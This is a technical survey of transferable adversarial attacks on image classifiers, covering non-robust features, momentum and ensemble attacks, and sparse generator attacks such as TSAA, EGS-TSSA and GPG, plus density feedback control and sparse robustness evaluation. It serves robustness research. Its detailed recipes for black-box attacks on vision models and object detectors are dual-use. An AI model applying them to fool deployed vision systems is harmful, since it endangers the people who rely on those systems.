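A non-robust feature is correlated with an image's correct label, but a small perturbation can break that correlation. It might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. People don't notice it, but training a network only for accuracy encourages the network to use it. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same features, so changing a shared feature can mislead all the networks that use it.

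Their best-known experiment asks whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target class at random, for example "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until a trained network labels it "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat". To a person it still shows a dog, so the label looks wrong.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the stored images alone.
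5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. The visible content of the training images carried no information about their labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list. Visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have done worse than guessing, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the architectures that learned most from relabelled images were the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. This links the features to transfer more directly than the accuracy figures do, although the number of architectures was small.

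### Where the explanations conflict

Shared directions describe the overlap between two networks but not its cause, so they are compatible with either of the other explanations. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) likewise treats local linearity and the high dimension of images as explanations that can both be true.

The explanations conflict over what a perturbation contains. If it only exploits the way a near-linear model adds up many small changes, a new network need not learn anything about real cats from it. The relabelling experiment shows that a new network does learn something about them. Linearity may still explain how faint features add up to a large effect on the output, so the experiment counts against linearity only as a complete explanation.

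Not all adversarial examples contain useful features. In a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer, and from which a new network learned nothing useful. Some perturbations therefore exploit errors specific to one model. Tramèr and colleagues had considered the hypothesis that attacks transfer between any two models that are accurate but not robust, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that they also gave a counterexample. The feature account can accommodate this because two accurate models may rely on different sets of predictive features when a task offers several.

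*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a form of transfer whose causes matter mainly early in training, so one mechanism may not explain every case.

### Overfitting to the source model

A perturbation can contain both features that other models share and errors peculiar to the source model. An attack with many steps exploits whatever raises the source's loss, so its later steps may fit quirks that no other network has, much as a network can memorise its training set. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018) reports that, on ImageNet, a ten-step attack fooled its source more often than the one-step method but transferred less well.

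The remedy in that paper is to keep a running total of past gradients and step in its direction:

$$g_{s+1} = \mu\, g_s + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^s, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^s, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{s+1} = \Pi\left(x^s + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{s+1})\right)$$

Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is 0.3, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3 over four steps, and the negative value is a local quirk of the source model. Without momentum, the attack lowers the pixel's value at the third step and raises it at the others. With momentum (μ = 1), the attack follows the running totals, which are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, so it raises the value every time. Between two undefended Inception networks from the 2010s, momentum roughly doubled the multi-step attack's transfer rate.

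Input transformations change the image instead. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) lists two common ones, resizing the image at random before computing the gradient and shifting the image. A perturbation should survive these changes if it acts on a feature the models share, but it gains little from them if it works only when exactly aligned with the source model's filters.

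An ensemble attack raises the combined loss of several source models. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel has a shared part of 0.2, and each model adds its own random part, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. With one source model, the sign of the slope matches the shared part 63% of the time. Averaging over nine independent models cuts the standard deviation of the random part to 0.2, and the signs then match 84% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the models' random parts are correlated, as they probably are for networks of similar design.

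Targeted attacks transfer less often than untargeted ones because the victim model must assign the attacker's chosen label, not just any wrong label. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success, so the targeted success rate can't be higher on the same perturbed images.

Suppose the source model's logits are 8 for the correct class, 5 for the target and 4 for a third class. A perturbation that lowers the correct class's logit by 2 and raises the target's by 2 makes the target win by 7 to 6. If the same perturbation has half that effect on a victim model with logits of 8, 5 and 7.5, they become 7, 6 and 7.5, so the victim misclassifies the image but picks the third class instead of the target. Something similar happened with MetaMind's classifier, which, as ε grew, labelled most altered digits as 4 or 8, whatever they had been. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the threes as eights.

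Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that, on ImageNet, targeted attacks made with existing methods almost never caused another model to predict the attacker's chosen label. When they crafted the attacks using an ensemble of source models, a large proportion succeeded.

### What sparse perturbations show about shared features

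A dense perturbation covers the whole picture, so it's harder to see which features it changes than with a sparse one. Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on VGG-16, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 and looked at where the changed pixels fell in ImageNet photographs of animals. On all three networks, these pixels were around parts that matter to people, mainly the head. For example, each network mistook a perturbed Chihuahua for a French bulldog and a perturbed ostrich for a crane.

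The perturbed pixels matched only approximately across networks. They clustered or spread out differently on each one and did not consistently fall on any particular feature, such as the eyes or ears. The perturbations also transferred poorly, fooling the other networks on 8.2% to 28.2% of images. Modas and colleagues concluded that the networks share some semantic information but that the perturbations mostly depend on the network.

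On CIFAR-10, with a single ResNet-18, the changed pixels sometimes resembled the wrong class. When a bird was misclassified as a plane, the pixels seemed to trace wings, a tail or a turbine. When the wrong label was "deer", they lay around the head in a pattern like antlers.

All of this rests on visual inspection. Modas and colleagues didn't measure how often the pixels fell on the head, or how often they would do so by chance when an animal's face fills much of the picture. People also readily see shapes, such as antlers, in scattered dots. The low transfer rates don't prove that the networks use different features, because SparseFool stops when the source model's label changes, so its perturbations may be too weak to fool another model. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations transferred poorly for the same reason, but transferred much better when enlarged.

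Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, revisited these results and suggested that sparse perturbations match human intuition well but are more specific to each architecture than dense ones. SparseFool still fooled a network on every image after the network had been trained against dense attacks, which Modas takes as further evidence that the two kinds exploit different features. It is less certain that sparse attacks transfer worse than dense ones, because Papernot and colleagues had found that JSMA, a sparse attack, transferred about as well as the fast gradient sign method, a dense one, at comparable magnitudes.

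Lin and colleagues went further and tried to identify what each group of changed pixels does. Their attack starts from a dense, multi-step perturbation, on the grounds that different networks learn similar boundaries and such perturbations transfer well. It then learns a weight for every colour value and discards those with low weights. It counts the remaining values with a step function, whose derivative it replaces with a narrow bell curve when computing gradients. Each remaining value moves in the direction the dense attack chose, by its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 can therefore move to 0 or 0.4, and a value of 0.5 can move to 0 or 1.

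The attack changed 57 colour values on average to fool VGG-16 on ImageNet. In one example, changing four values in a picture of a panda made VGG-19, a related model that the attack had not used, label it "mink" with 97.9% confidence. The dense perturbation had led VGG-19 to the same label.

To interpret the noise, Lin and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the image regions supporting a network's prediction. On a clean photograph that VGG-16 labelled "candle", Grad-CAM highlighted the wick. After the attack, VGG-16 labelled the image "toilet tissue". Lin and colleagues use the term "obscuring noise" for the changed pixels that covered the wick, because they hide the true class. Other changed pixels lay within a shape like a roll of tissue, and the paper calls these "leading noise" because they suggest the false class. It describes the same division in a photograph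 of a canoe that a ResNet-50 mistook for a wing.

The distinction is plausible. JSMA's score already combines a pixel's effect on the target class with its effect on all the others, and the antlers that Modas and colleagues saw would be leading noise. But Lin and colleagues show only two images and drew the boundaries between the groups by eye. They also compared a map for "candle" on the clean image with a map for "toilet tissue" on the altered one. Grad-CAM gives different maps for different classes on the same image, so some of the difference may not come from the noise. A map for "toilet tissue" on the clean image would have separated the effect of the noise from the effect of changing the class.

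A more direct test would apply each group of pixels alone and record the logits. Obscuring noise should mainly lower the true class's logit, and leading noise should mainly raise the false class's. It would also help to know that few of the changed pixels are redundant, since a redundant pixel could be credited with a role it doesn't have. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with ten others but not with σ-zero, which needed to change a median of five colour values on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18. However, the two evaluations used different networks and different ways of averaging.

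They also didn't test whether either kind of noise transfers better. If networks recognise a candle by its wick, hiding the wick should help an untargeted attack fool many of them. A targeted attack would also need leading noise that has the same effect on the victim model. Their transfer tests used only VGG and ResNet, which are convolutional networks, so the results can't show whether vision transformers rely on the same features.

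## Few-pixel attacks on unseen models

In 2026, Song and Jung measured how often sparse attacks transfer to convolutional networks and to vision transformers. They computed every perturbation on a ResNet-50, aiming to change about 10% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. Each colour value could change by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested the altered images on five victim models of each kind. The table shows success rates in percent.

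| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 (source) | Wide ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Mean, convolutional | Mean, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.00 | 100.00 | 29.27 | 10.09 | 18.78 | 6.85 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.99 | 99.95 | 22.59 | 6.93 | 14.46 | 5.65 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 9.99 | 99.95 | 32.99 | 9.93 | 20.27 | 6.93 |
| SparseFool | 12.90 | 100.00 | 18.24 | 9.04 | 13.67 | 4.58 |
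| GreedyFool | 12.72 | 100.00 | 24.40 | 9.01 | 15.60 | 5.91 |

These attacks nearly always succeeded on the source model, but the best of them fooled the other convolutional networks about one time in five and the transformers one time in fourteen. Every attack transferred best to Wide ResNet-50, a wider version of the source, but none succeeded there on more than a third of the images. Changing more pixels didn't help SparseFool or GreedyFool, which both transferred less often than PGD0.

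### Why two tests of Sparse-PGD disagree

Zhong and Liu describe Sparse-PGD's transfer success rate as high. Their figures are much higher than Song and Jung's, but the two tests differ in almost every way.

| | Zhong and Liu | Song and Jung |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels |
| Source and victim | VGG11 and ResNet-18, in both directions | ResNet-50 to ten other networks |
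| Density | 2% (20 pixels) | 10% (about 5,000 pixels) |
| Magnitude limit | None | 10/255 |
| Transfer rate, projected | 43.9% and 48.0% | 5.65% and 14.46% (means) |
| Transfer rate, unprojected | 40.0% and 56.7% | 6.93% and 20.27% (means) |

Zhong and Liu compared their attack with Sparse-RS, which reached 28.4% and 37.4% on the same pairs of networks, so 40% to 57% is high by comparison. They also tripled both of the attack's step sizes for this test.

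The magnitude limit probably matters more than the number of pixels. Changing 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to their full range can change the picture's colour values by an average of up to 0.020. Changing 10% of an ImageNet picture's pixels by at most 10/255 allows an average of only 0.004, a fifth as much. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* tests three of the same attacks on ImageNet with and without the limit, and the results support this explanation. From a ResNet-50 to three other convolutional networks, PGD0 had a mean transfer rate of 26.9% when it changed 0.6% of the pixels without a limit, but only 17.9% when it changed 10% under a limit of 10/255. Between the same two settings, SparseFool fell from 25.4% to 13.2% and GreedyFool from 34.4% to 16.8%.

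Even without a limit, none of these averages reaches 40%, so the limit doesn't explain the whole gap. The rest may come from the smaller images or the choice of victim models. Zhong and Liu tested only convolutional networks, whereas half of Song and Jung's victim models were transformers.

Transfer also depends on when an attack stops. GreedyFool normally stops as soon as the source model errs. With this rule, it changed 0.22% of the pixels, and an average of 4.4% of its images fooled the three other networks. When it had to continue until the wrong class led by 15 logits, it changed 0.75% of the pixels and the average rose to 34.4%. Sparse-PGD's published algorithm also stops at the first success. If Song and Jung kept that rule, their figures understate how well Sparse-PGD could transfer with the same pixels.

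Lin and colleagues report that their attack transfers better than earlier sparse attacks. It computes a separate perturbation for each image, starting with a dense one. Other methods avoid optimising a perturbation for each image.

### TSAA: a network that produces the perturbation

To reduce overfitting to the source model, *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (TSAA) trains a single generator network on the whole ImageNet training set. The generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Its parameters have to work for all the training images, so a quirk that helps on only one image has little influence on them.

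The generator has three parts. An encoder $E$ compresses the image, using three layers that each halve its height and width, followed by six residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added back to their output). Two decoders of the same design then expand the result to full size. One produces three noise values per pixel, and the other produces a single score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

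$$z = E(x), \qquad p = \varepsilon \cdot D_1(z), \qquad s = D_2(z)$$

Multiplying by ε keeps the noise within the magnitude limit. Rounding the scores gives the mask $m$, which is 1 where the score is above 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The altered image is $x + p \odot m$, which uses the same product of noise and mask as SAPF and Sparse-PGD.

Rounding has a derivative of zero, so a generator that rounded every score during training couldn't learn where to place the noise. If it rounded none, it would come to rely on half-selected pixels, which don't exist in the finished attack. TSAA therefore rounds each score with probability one half at every training step. Unrounded scores enter the mask unchanged and receive gradients through it. The table shows one training step for four pixels, with illustrative scores.

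| Pixel | Score | Rounded at this step | Mask during training | Gradient through the mask | Mask in the finished attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | No | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | No | 0.6 | Yes | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | Yes | 0 | No | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | No | 0.1 | Yes | 0 |

At the next step the draw is different, so over time every pixel gets both treatments.

The training loss has three terms:

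$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_s \|m\|_1 + \lambda_q \|s - m\|_2$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss on the source model. The sparse loss is the sum of the mask's values, 1.7 in the example. The quantisation loss measures how far the scores are from their rounded values. Only A and C contribute here, with differences of 0.1 and 0.4, for a loss of 0.41. This loss pulls A's score towards 1 and C's towards 0, so that the final rounding changes them less. The weights λ determine how much each term counts.

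Once the generator is trained, attacking a new image takes one pass through it, about six milliseconds. GreedyFool took about 85 seconds per image in its slowest configuration on Inception-v3. These times exclude training, so the generator saves time overall only if the attacker has many images to attack.

### How well TSAA transfers

The table gives results for attacks built on Inception-v3 using 5,000 ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels. GreedyFool continued after its first success until the wrong class led by 15 logits in the tests without a limit and by 40 in the others.

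| Attack | Magnitude limit | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | None | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| GreedyFool | None | 0.67% | 100.00% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| TSAA | None | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| PGD0 | 10/255 | 14.54% | 97.89% | 9.70% | 12.73% | 8.16% |
| GreedyFool | 10/255 | 18.19% | 100.00% | 10.67% | 11.24% | 6.67% |
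| TSAA | 10/255 | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |

TSAA fooled the ResNet-50 on 63.76% of images by changing about 411 pixels, or 0.46% of each image. Under the limit, it changed about 12,900 pixels and still fooled the model less often. The tradeoff was that TSAA fooled the source model less often than GreedyFool, which succeeded every time.

Without a limit, TSAA fooled the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 more often than the network it was built on. Some of the 85.94% on VGG-16 may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to bright specks, but this effect has not been measured with random specks at the same density. In the SparseFool control test, random changes fooled ImageNet networks on at most 18% of images, but that test changed fewer pixels.

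TSAA lost its advantage in one direction, from a ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. Without a limit, it succeeded on 25.90% of images, against 29.12% for GreedyFool. With the limit of 10/255, it succeeded on 9.20%, the lowest rate among the attacks at comparable density. Its developers suggest that the different image sizes used to train the two networks may be the cause.

Density strongly affects transfer when the noise is faint. With the limit at 10/255, lowering the weight on the sparse loss raised TSAA's density from 8% to 39% and its transfer rate from Inception-v3 to the ResNet-50 from 32.8% to 86.8%. Two generators that change almost every pixel reached 82.4% and 89.0%. An attacker can thus leave about 60% of the picture unchanged with little loss of transfer, but leaving about 90% unchanged lowers the transfer rate sharply.

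### What training on many images contributes

TSAA's developers also removed or replaced parts of the attack, again with Inception-v3 as the source and no magnitude limit.

| Version | Density | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 46.22% |
| No rounding during training | 0.47% | 19.92% | 29.06% | 21.44% |
| Straight-through estimator | 3.26% | 39.30% | 50.06% | 38.16% |
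| No quantisation loss | 0.93% | 53.04% | 51.94% | 40.92% |
| A new generator for each image | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 23.28% |
| One array instead of noise and mask | 82.88% | – | – | – |

With one array instead of two, the sparse loss acted directly on the perturbation, and the attack still changed 82.88% of the pixels. AutoAdversary's ablation gave a similar result.

The straight-through estimator, a common alternative to random rounding, rounds every score but computes gradients as if it hadn't. In this test it changed seven times as many pixels as random rounding and still transferred less often. Training without any rounding hurt even the attack on the source model, since the attack uses rounded masks and the generator had never been trained on them.

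The test with a new generator for each image comes closest to isolating overfitting. This single-image version fooled the source model more often than the complete attack did, at 87.07% against 61.24%, but it fooled DenseNet-161 only half as often. Training on many images therefore improves transfer but weakens the attack on the source. The single-image version still did much better on the ResNet-50 than PGD0 or GreedyFool at similar density, so producing the noise with a convolutional network seems to help as well, perhaps because such a network tends to produce regular patterns.

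Targeted attacks hardly transferred. TSAA used one generator trained to make networks predict "vulture" and another trained for "bubble", with no limit on perturbation magnitude. Each generator succeeded on about 35% of images on Inception-v3, the source model. The three victim models classified at most 0.40% of images as "vulture" and 3.66% to 10.38% as "bubble". GreedyFool produced the chosen label for almost every image on the source model but for at most 0.16% on the other models.

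In the same test, Inception-v3 classified none of PGD0's images as "bubble", but VGG-16 classified 6.50% of them that way. Scattered bright specks may simply push VGG-16 towards "bubble". If so, part of TSAA's success with this label has little to do with transfer from the source model.

### Choosing the region or guiding the noise

TSAA puts its noise in different places depending on the source model. The generator trained on Inception-v3 tended to place noise in the parts of the image that matter for classification, while the one trained on ResNet-50 largely avoided them. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) aims to make these patterns more alike. If different networks rely on the same part of an image to recognise an object, noise placed there should affect more of them.

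Their attack, EGS-TSSA, adds a restriction on where TSAA may place its noise:

1. Compute a map of the source model's important regions from its gradients and internal features, in the manner of Grad-CAM.
2. Divide the image into square blocks, 8 by 8 pixels for a ResNet-50 and 13 by 13 for Inception-v3. This gives 784 and 529 blocks.
3. Score each block by the Euclidean length of the map's values inside it, and keep the top 60%.
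4. Set the mask to zero in all the other blocks. Within the blocks that remain, the generator chooses individual pixels as before.

A strong sparse loss at the start of training tended to empty the mask completely, so Ming and colleagues train the generator in two stages. In the first stage, the generator looks for vulnerable places with only mild guidance from the blocks and no sparse loss. The second stage adds the sparse loss and strengthens the guidance.

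The table shows mean transfer rates to the three victims in the original TSAA tests. The EGS-TSSA figures are for the better of its two versions. Each pair of attacks had nearly the same density.

| Source | Magnitude limit | TSAA | EGS-TSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 10/255 | 41.56% | 47.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 10/255 | 33.29% | 39.10% |
| Inception-v3 | None | 65.31% | 67.20% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 57.35% | 62.05% |

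The restriction helped on average, but it lowered the rate from 51.18% to 44.86% for attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to DenseNet-161 under the limit. TSAA's noise, which lay mostly outside the important regions, evidently transferred better to DenseNet-161.

Targeted attacks improved much more. For the label "bubble", the mean rate on the victims rose from 7.71% to 37.65% with Inception-v3 as the source, and from 6.47% to 17.25% with a ResNet-50. Ming and colleagues tested no other target, and "bubble" had already been far easier than "vulture". This shows that targeted sparse attacks can transfer for at least one label, but not that they generally do.

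Transformers remained difficult to fool. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, EGS-TSSA fooled four of them on an average of 18.44% of images crafted on Inception-v3 and 14.08% of those crafted on a ResNet-50, compared with 16.40% and 11.43% for TSAA. Ming and colleagues think that perturbations built on convolutional networks have a continuous structure, which a transformer breaks up when it divides the image into patches, but they didn't test this explanation.

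The same generators also reduced the accuracy of networks that do other jobs. For three networks that label every pixel of a scene, the average overlap with the correct labels fell from 64.6% on clean images to 53.0% with noise from TSAA's ResNet-50 generator and 43.5% with noise from EGS-TSSA's. For five object detectors, average precision fell from 35.1 to 23.3 with TSAA and 20.8 with EGS-TSSA.

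GPG, an attack that Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, changes the noise values rather than their position. According to Song and Jung, it trains the generator to produce noise that resembles PGD perturbations for particular classes. These perturbations may carry features of their classes, and Ilyas and colleagues found that such features help attacks transfer. In Song and Jung's tests, GPG transferred better than TSAA, averaging 32.99% on convolutional networks compared with TSAA's 25.23%.

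### Density Feedback Control

All three generators set their density indirectly, through the weight λ on the sparse loss. No formula predicts the density a given weight will produce, and that density changes as training proceeds. To reach 10% density, Song and Jung had to more than double GPG's weight in the last stage of training and cut EGS-TSSA's to a quarter.

These late corrections can make the attack transfer less well. With a fixed weight, GPG's density stayed between 15% and 18% through the middle of training. When Song and Jung raised the weight to bring the density down to 12%, the mean transfer rate over all ten victims fell from 24.7% to 19.9% in one epoch (a full pass through the training images).

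Their method, Density Feedback Control, adjusts the weight after every epoch. Let $d_t$ be the average density during epoch $t$ and $d^*$ the target. The update is

$$e_t = \frac{d_t - d^*}{d^*}, \qquad a_{t+1} = (1-c)\,a_t + g\,e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_t + a_{t+1})$$

The error $e_t$ is positive when the attack changes too many pixels. The adjustment $a_{t+1}$ depends on this error and a share of the previous adjustment. The damping constant $c$ sets how much of the previous adjustment to drop, and the gain $g$ is the starting weight rounded down to a power of ten. AutoAdversary also ties its penalty to the number of selected values, but does so while attacking a single image.

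The table shows the weight over four epochs, with λ starting at 0.0001, a target of 10% and $c = 0.5$. The densities are illustrative, and the last two columns are in units of 0.0001.

| Density in the epoch | Error | Adjustment | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 8% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 4% | −0.6 | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | −0.5 | −0.6 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the density is three times the target, so the error is 2 and the weight triples. By the second epoch the density is already too low, but the weight still rises because half of the earlier adjustment carries over. The weight begins to fall in the third epoch. With $c = 1$ nothing carries over, and the weight would have dropped to 2.8 in the second epoch.

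The density behaved similarly when Song and Jung applied the method to GPG. With $c = 0.5$, it fell to about 4%, then rose to a final 10.8%. With $c = 1$, it settled near the target sooner. The final transfer rates over the ten victims were almost identical for these two values, at 27.76% and 27.72%. With $c = 0.25$, the density overshot and ended at 12.6%.

The next table compares fixed weights with feedback, using $c = 0.5$. The transfer rates are means over the same five convolutional networks and five transformers as at the start of the section.

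| Attack | Density, fixed | Density, feedback | Convolutional, fixed | Convolutional, feedback | Transformers, fixed | Transformers, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 10.86% | 9.99% | 25.23% | 40.83% | 7.48% | 12.65% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 10.82% | 32.99% | 42.09% | 9.08% | 13.45% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 10.89% | 29.24% | 29.54% | 8.87% | 8.47% |

TSAA and GPG improved while changing fewer pixels, but two victim models account for 94% of TSAA's gain on convolutional networks. Its rate rose from 32.30% to 75.33% on Wide ResNet-50 and from 28.71% to 59.13% on DenseNet-161. It fell slightly on VGG-16 and Inception-v3, and GPG's rate fell by more than four percentage points on each. The mean rates don't show that feedback helped most on just two networks, one of them closely related to the source model.

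To find the reason, Song and Jung studied the pixels that GPG drops during training. In every epoch they examined, the generator replaced more than 30% of the pixels it had been using. They compared restoring the dropped pixels with adding the same number of random ones. With a fixed weight, the dropped pixels raised the transfer rate by 4.7 to 7.6 percentage points more than random pixels did. With feedback, the difference was at most 4.1 points. A fixed weight thus seems to make the generator discard more of the useful pixels, although this analysis covers only one random seed.

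In EGS-TSSA, the restriction to important blocks keeps feedback from improving transfer. Feedback can change how many pixels the generator uses, but not which blocks are permitted. Song and Jung tested the pixels that the generator proposed before the restriction removed any, along with those it had just dropped. The mean transfer rate was 25.36% with feedback and 22.44% without. After the restriction, it was 16.74% with feedback and 17.19% without, so all of the improvement had come from pixels outside the permitted blocks.

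### How the reruns compare with the original results

Some of the gain from feedback depends on a weak baseline. The original TSAA test and Song and Jung's rerun both transferred attacks from a ResNet-50 to DenseNet-161 with a limit of 10/255 and a density near 10%, but the original test gave a rate of 51.18% and the rerun gave 28.71%. The table shows mean rates over Inception-v3, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, the three victim models that all the tests share.

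| Attack | Original test | Rerun, fixed weight | Rerun, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 33.29% | 27.21% | 36.55% |
| EGS-TSSA | 39.10% | 31.51% | 31.55% |
| GPG | – | 32.24% | 38.10% |

Feedback adds about three percentage points on these victims, instead of nine, when measured against the original TSAA result. The original EGS-TSSA result is higher than any in the reruns. The comparison is rough because the earlier tests used 5,000 images, while Song and Jung used 50,000 for the generators, and the networks may have had different weights. Song and Jung also trained every generator on the same 15-epoch schedule, modelled on GPG's, which may not suit the older attacks. The size of the benefit for TSAA is uncertain until someone reproduces the original figures.

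All the feedback results come from one source model, one dataset and one target density. The method still needs some tuning by hand. With the standard starting weight, TSAA's density dropped to zero after the first epochs, so Song and Jung halved the weight for that attack.

### Average density or a budget for each image

The densities above are averages. If an attack changes 4% of the pixels in one image, 9% in another and 17% in a third, its average is 10%, but the third image exceeds a 10% budget. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD stay within their budget on every image, but the generators don't. With fixed weights, more than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG changed over 10% of the pixels.

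Song and Jung therefore rescored the attacks, counting any perturbation that exceeded the budget as a failure. They ran PGD0 and Sparse-PGD separately for each budget. The table shows mean transfer rates in percent over all ten victim models.

| Attack | Average density near 10% | At most 10% of each image | At most 12% of each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 13.6 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
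| TSAA | 16.4 | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| GPG | 21.0 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| EGS-TSSA | 19.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| TSAA with feedback | 26.7 | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| GPG with feedback | 27.8 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 19.0 | 9.0 | 13.3 |

All three fixed-weight generators beat PGD0 when the pixel limit applies to average density, but the ranking reverses when it applies to each image. With at most 10% of the pixels in each image, TSAA falls to 6.41% and GPG to 7.95%, below PGD0 at 12.82%. A slightly looser limit closes most of the gap, and with a 12% limit GPG and PGD0 are practically level.

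Feedback restores the generators' lead, with 15.72% for TSAA and 13.74% for GPG at the 10% budget. But GPG leads the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD by only 0.14 percentage points, and Song and Jung tested Sparse-PGD on a sample a tenth the size, so those two are tied. TSAA's lead of about two points is more convincing.

Part of the improvement comes from a lower density, which brings more images within the budget, but the perturbations also became more effective. Song and Jung separated the two effects by comparing only the images on which both the fixed-weight and the feedback version of an attack kept to 10%. On these, feedback raised TSAA's success rate from 18.76% to 31.99% and GPG's from 26.64% to 35.52%.

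The strict rule treats a generator's perturbation that covers 10.1% of an image as a complete failure, although removing a few low-scoring pixels might bring it within the budget without undoing the attack. Song and Jung propose a different remedy for future work, basing the feedback on an upper quantile of the densities instead of their average. For example, if the attack kept the 90th percentile of the densities within the budget, at most a tenth of its perturbations would exceed it.

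## Measuring and improving robustness to few-pixel changes

Robust accuracy counts the images that survive the attacks an evaluator has tried, so it can overstate a network's robustness but not understate it. The overstatement can be very large. Zhong and Liu compared CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes to 20 pixels. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two of these networks. The first was trained on attacks generated by PGD0, and the second on attacks generated by Sparse-PGD.

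| Attack, 20 pixels | Trained with PGD0 | Trained with Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| SparseFool | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| SAIF | 67.9 | 84.9 |
| PGD0 | 61.1 | 86.1 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 27.3 | 84.6 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 37.9 | 81.7 |
| CornerSearch (1,000 images) | 24.1 | 69.9 |
| Sparse-RS | 4.9 | 61.8 |
| Both versions of Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS | 4.5 | 61.7 |

An evaluator who used only PGD0 would estimate the first network's robust accuracy at 61.1%, but the true figure is at most 4.5%. The second network has 61.7% robust accuracy under the hardest test in the table.

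Even on the second network, the gradient attacks make the network look more robust than it is. The best of them leaves 81.7% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, a random search that uses only the network's outputs, leaves 61.8%. Sparse-RS turns a correct classification into a wrong one on 28% of the test images, more than three times as many as the best gradient attack.

### Gradient masking

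An attacker who has the gradients also has the outputs, so access to gradients should never make an attack weaker. If a gradient attack does much worse than random search, the gradients are probably misleading, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

Suppose a grey pixel has brightness 0.2, and setting it to 1 would raise the loss by 2. If the loss dips slightly as the pixel brightens, before rising, the slope at 0.2 is negative, so a gradient attack darkens the pixel. Sparse-RS tries an extreme value such as 1 directly, measures the higher loss and keeps the change.

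Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the pixel budget, because cutting a perturbation back to k pixels after each step can move it in a very different direction from the gradient. But the budget has the same shape for every network, and Sparse-PGD loses to Sparse-RS mainly on networks trained against L∞ or sparse attacks. It beats Sparse-RS on networks trained against L1 or L2 attacks, so the training must matter too.

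Adversarial training can itself encourage gradient masking, because a network can withstand the attack used in training either by becoming robust or by developing gradients that mislead that attack. One result on ImageNet-100 fits the second possibility. On a network trained with Sparse-PGD, the older SAIF attack left 69.0% of images correctly classified, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD left about 78%, even though Sparse-PGD is the stronger attack on undefended networks. The CIFAR-10 network in the table doesn't show this reversal.

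### Sparse-AutoAttack

Evaluators of dense attacks often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of different attacks that needs no tuning. Zhong and Liu built a sparse counterpart, Sparse-AutoAttack, which produced the last row of the table. It runs three attacks in a cascade:

1. Attack every correctly classified image with the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, for up to 10,000 iterations.
2. Attack the images that survive with the projected version, again for up to 10,000 iterations.
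3. Attack the remaining images with Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all three attacks. The fast, effective attacks run first, so the slower random search has fewer images to process. Zhong and Liu left out some standard parts of AutoAttack, such as momentum and adaptive step sizes, because these didn't help under a pixel budget. They also left out targeted attacks, since a longer untargeted run was more effective for the same number of gradient computations.

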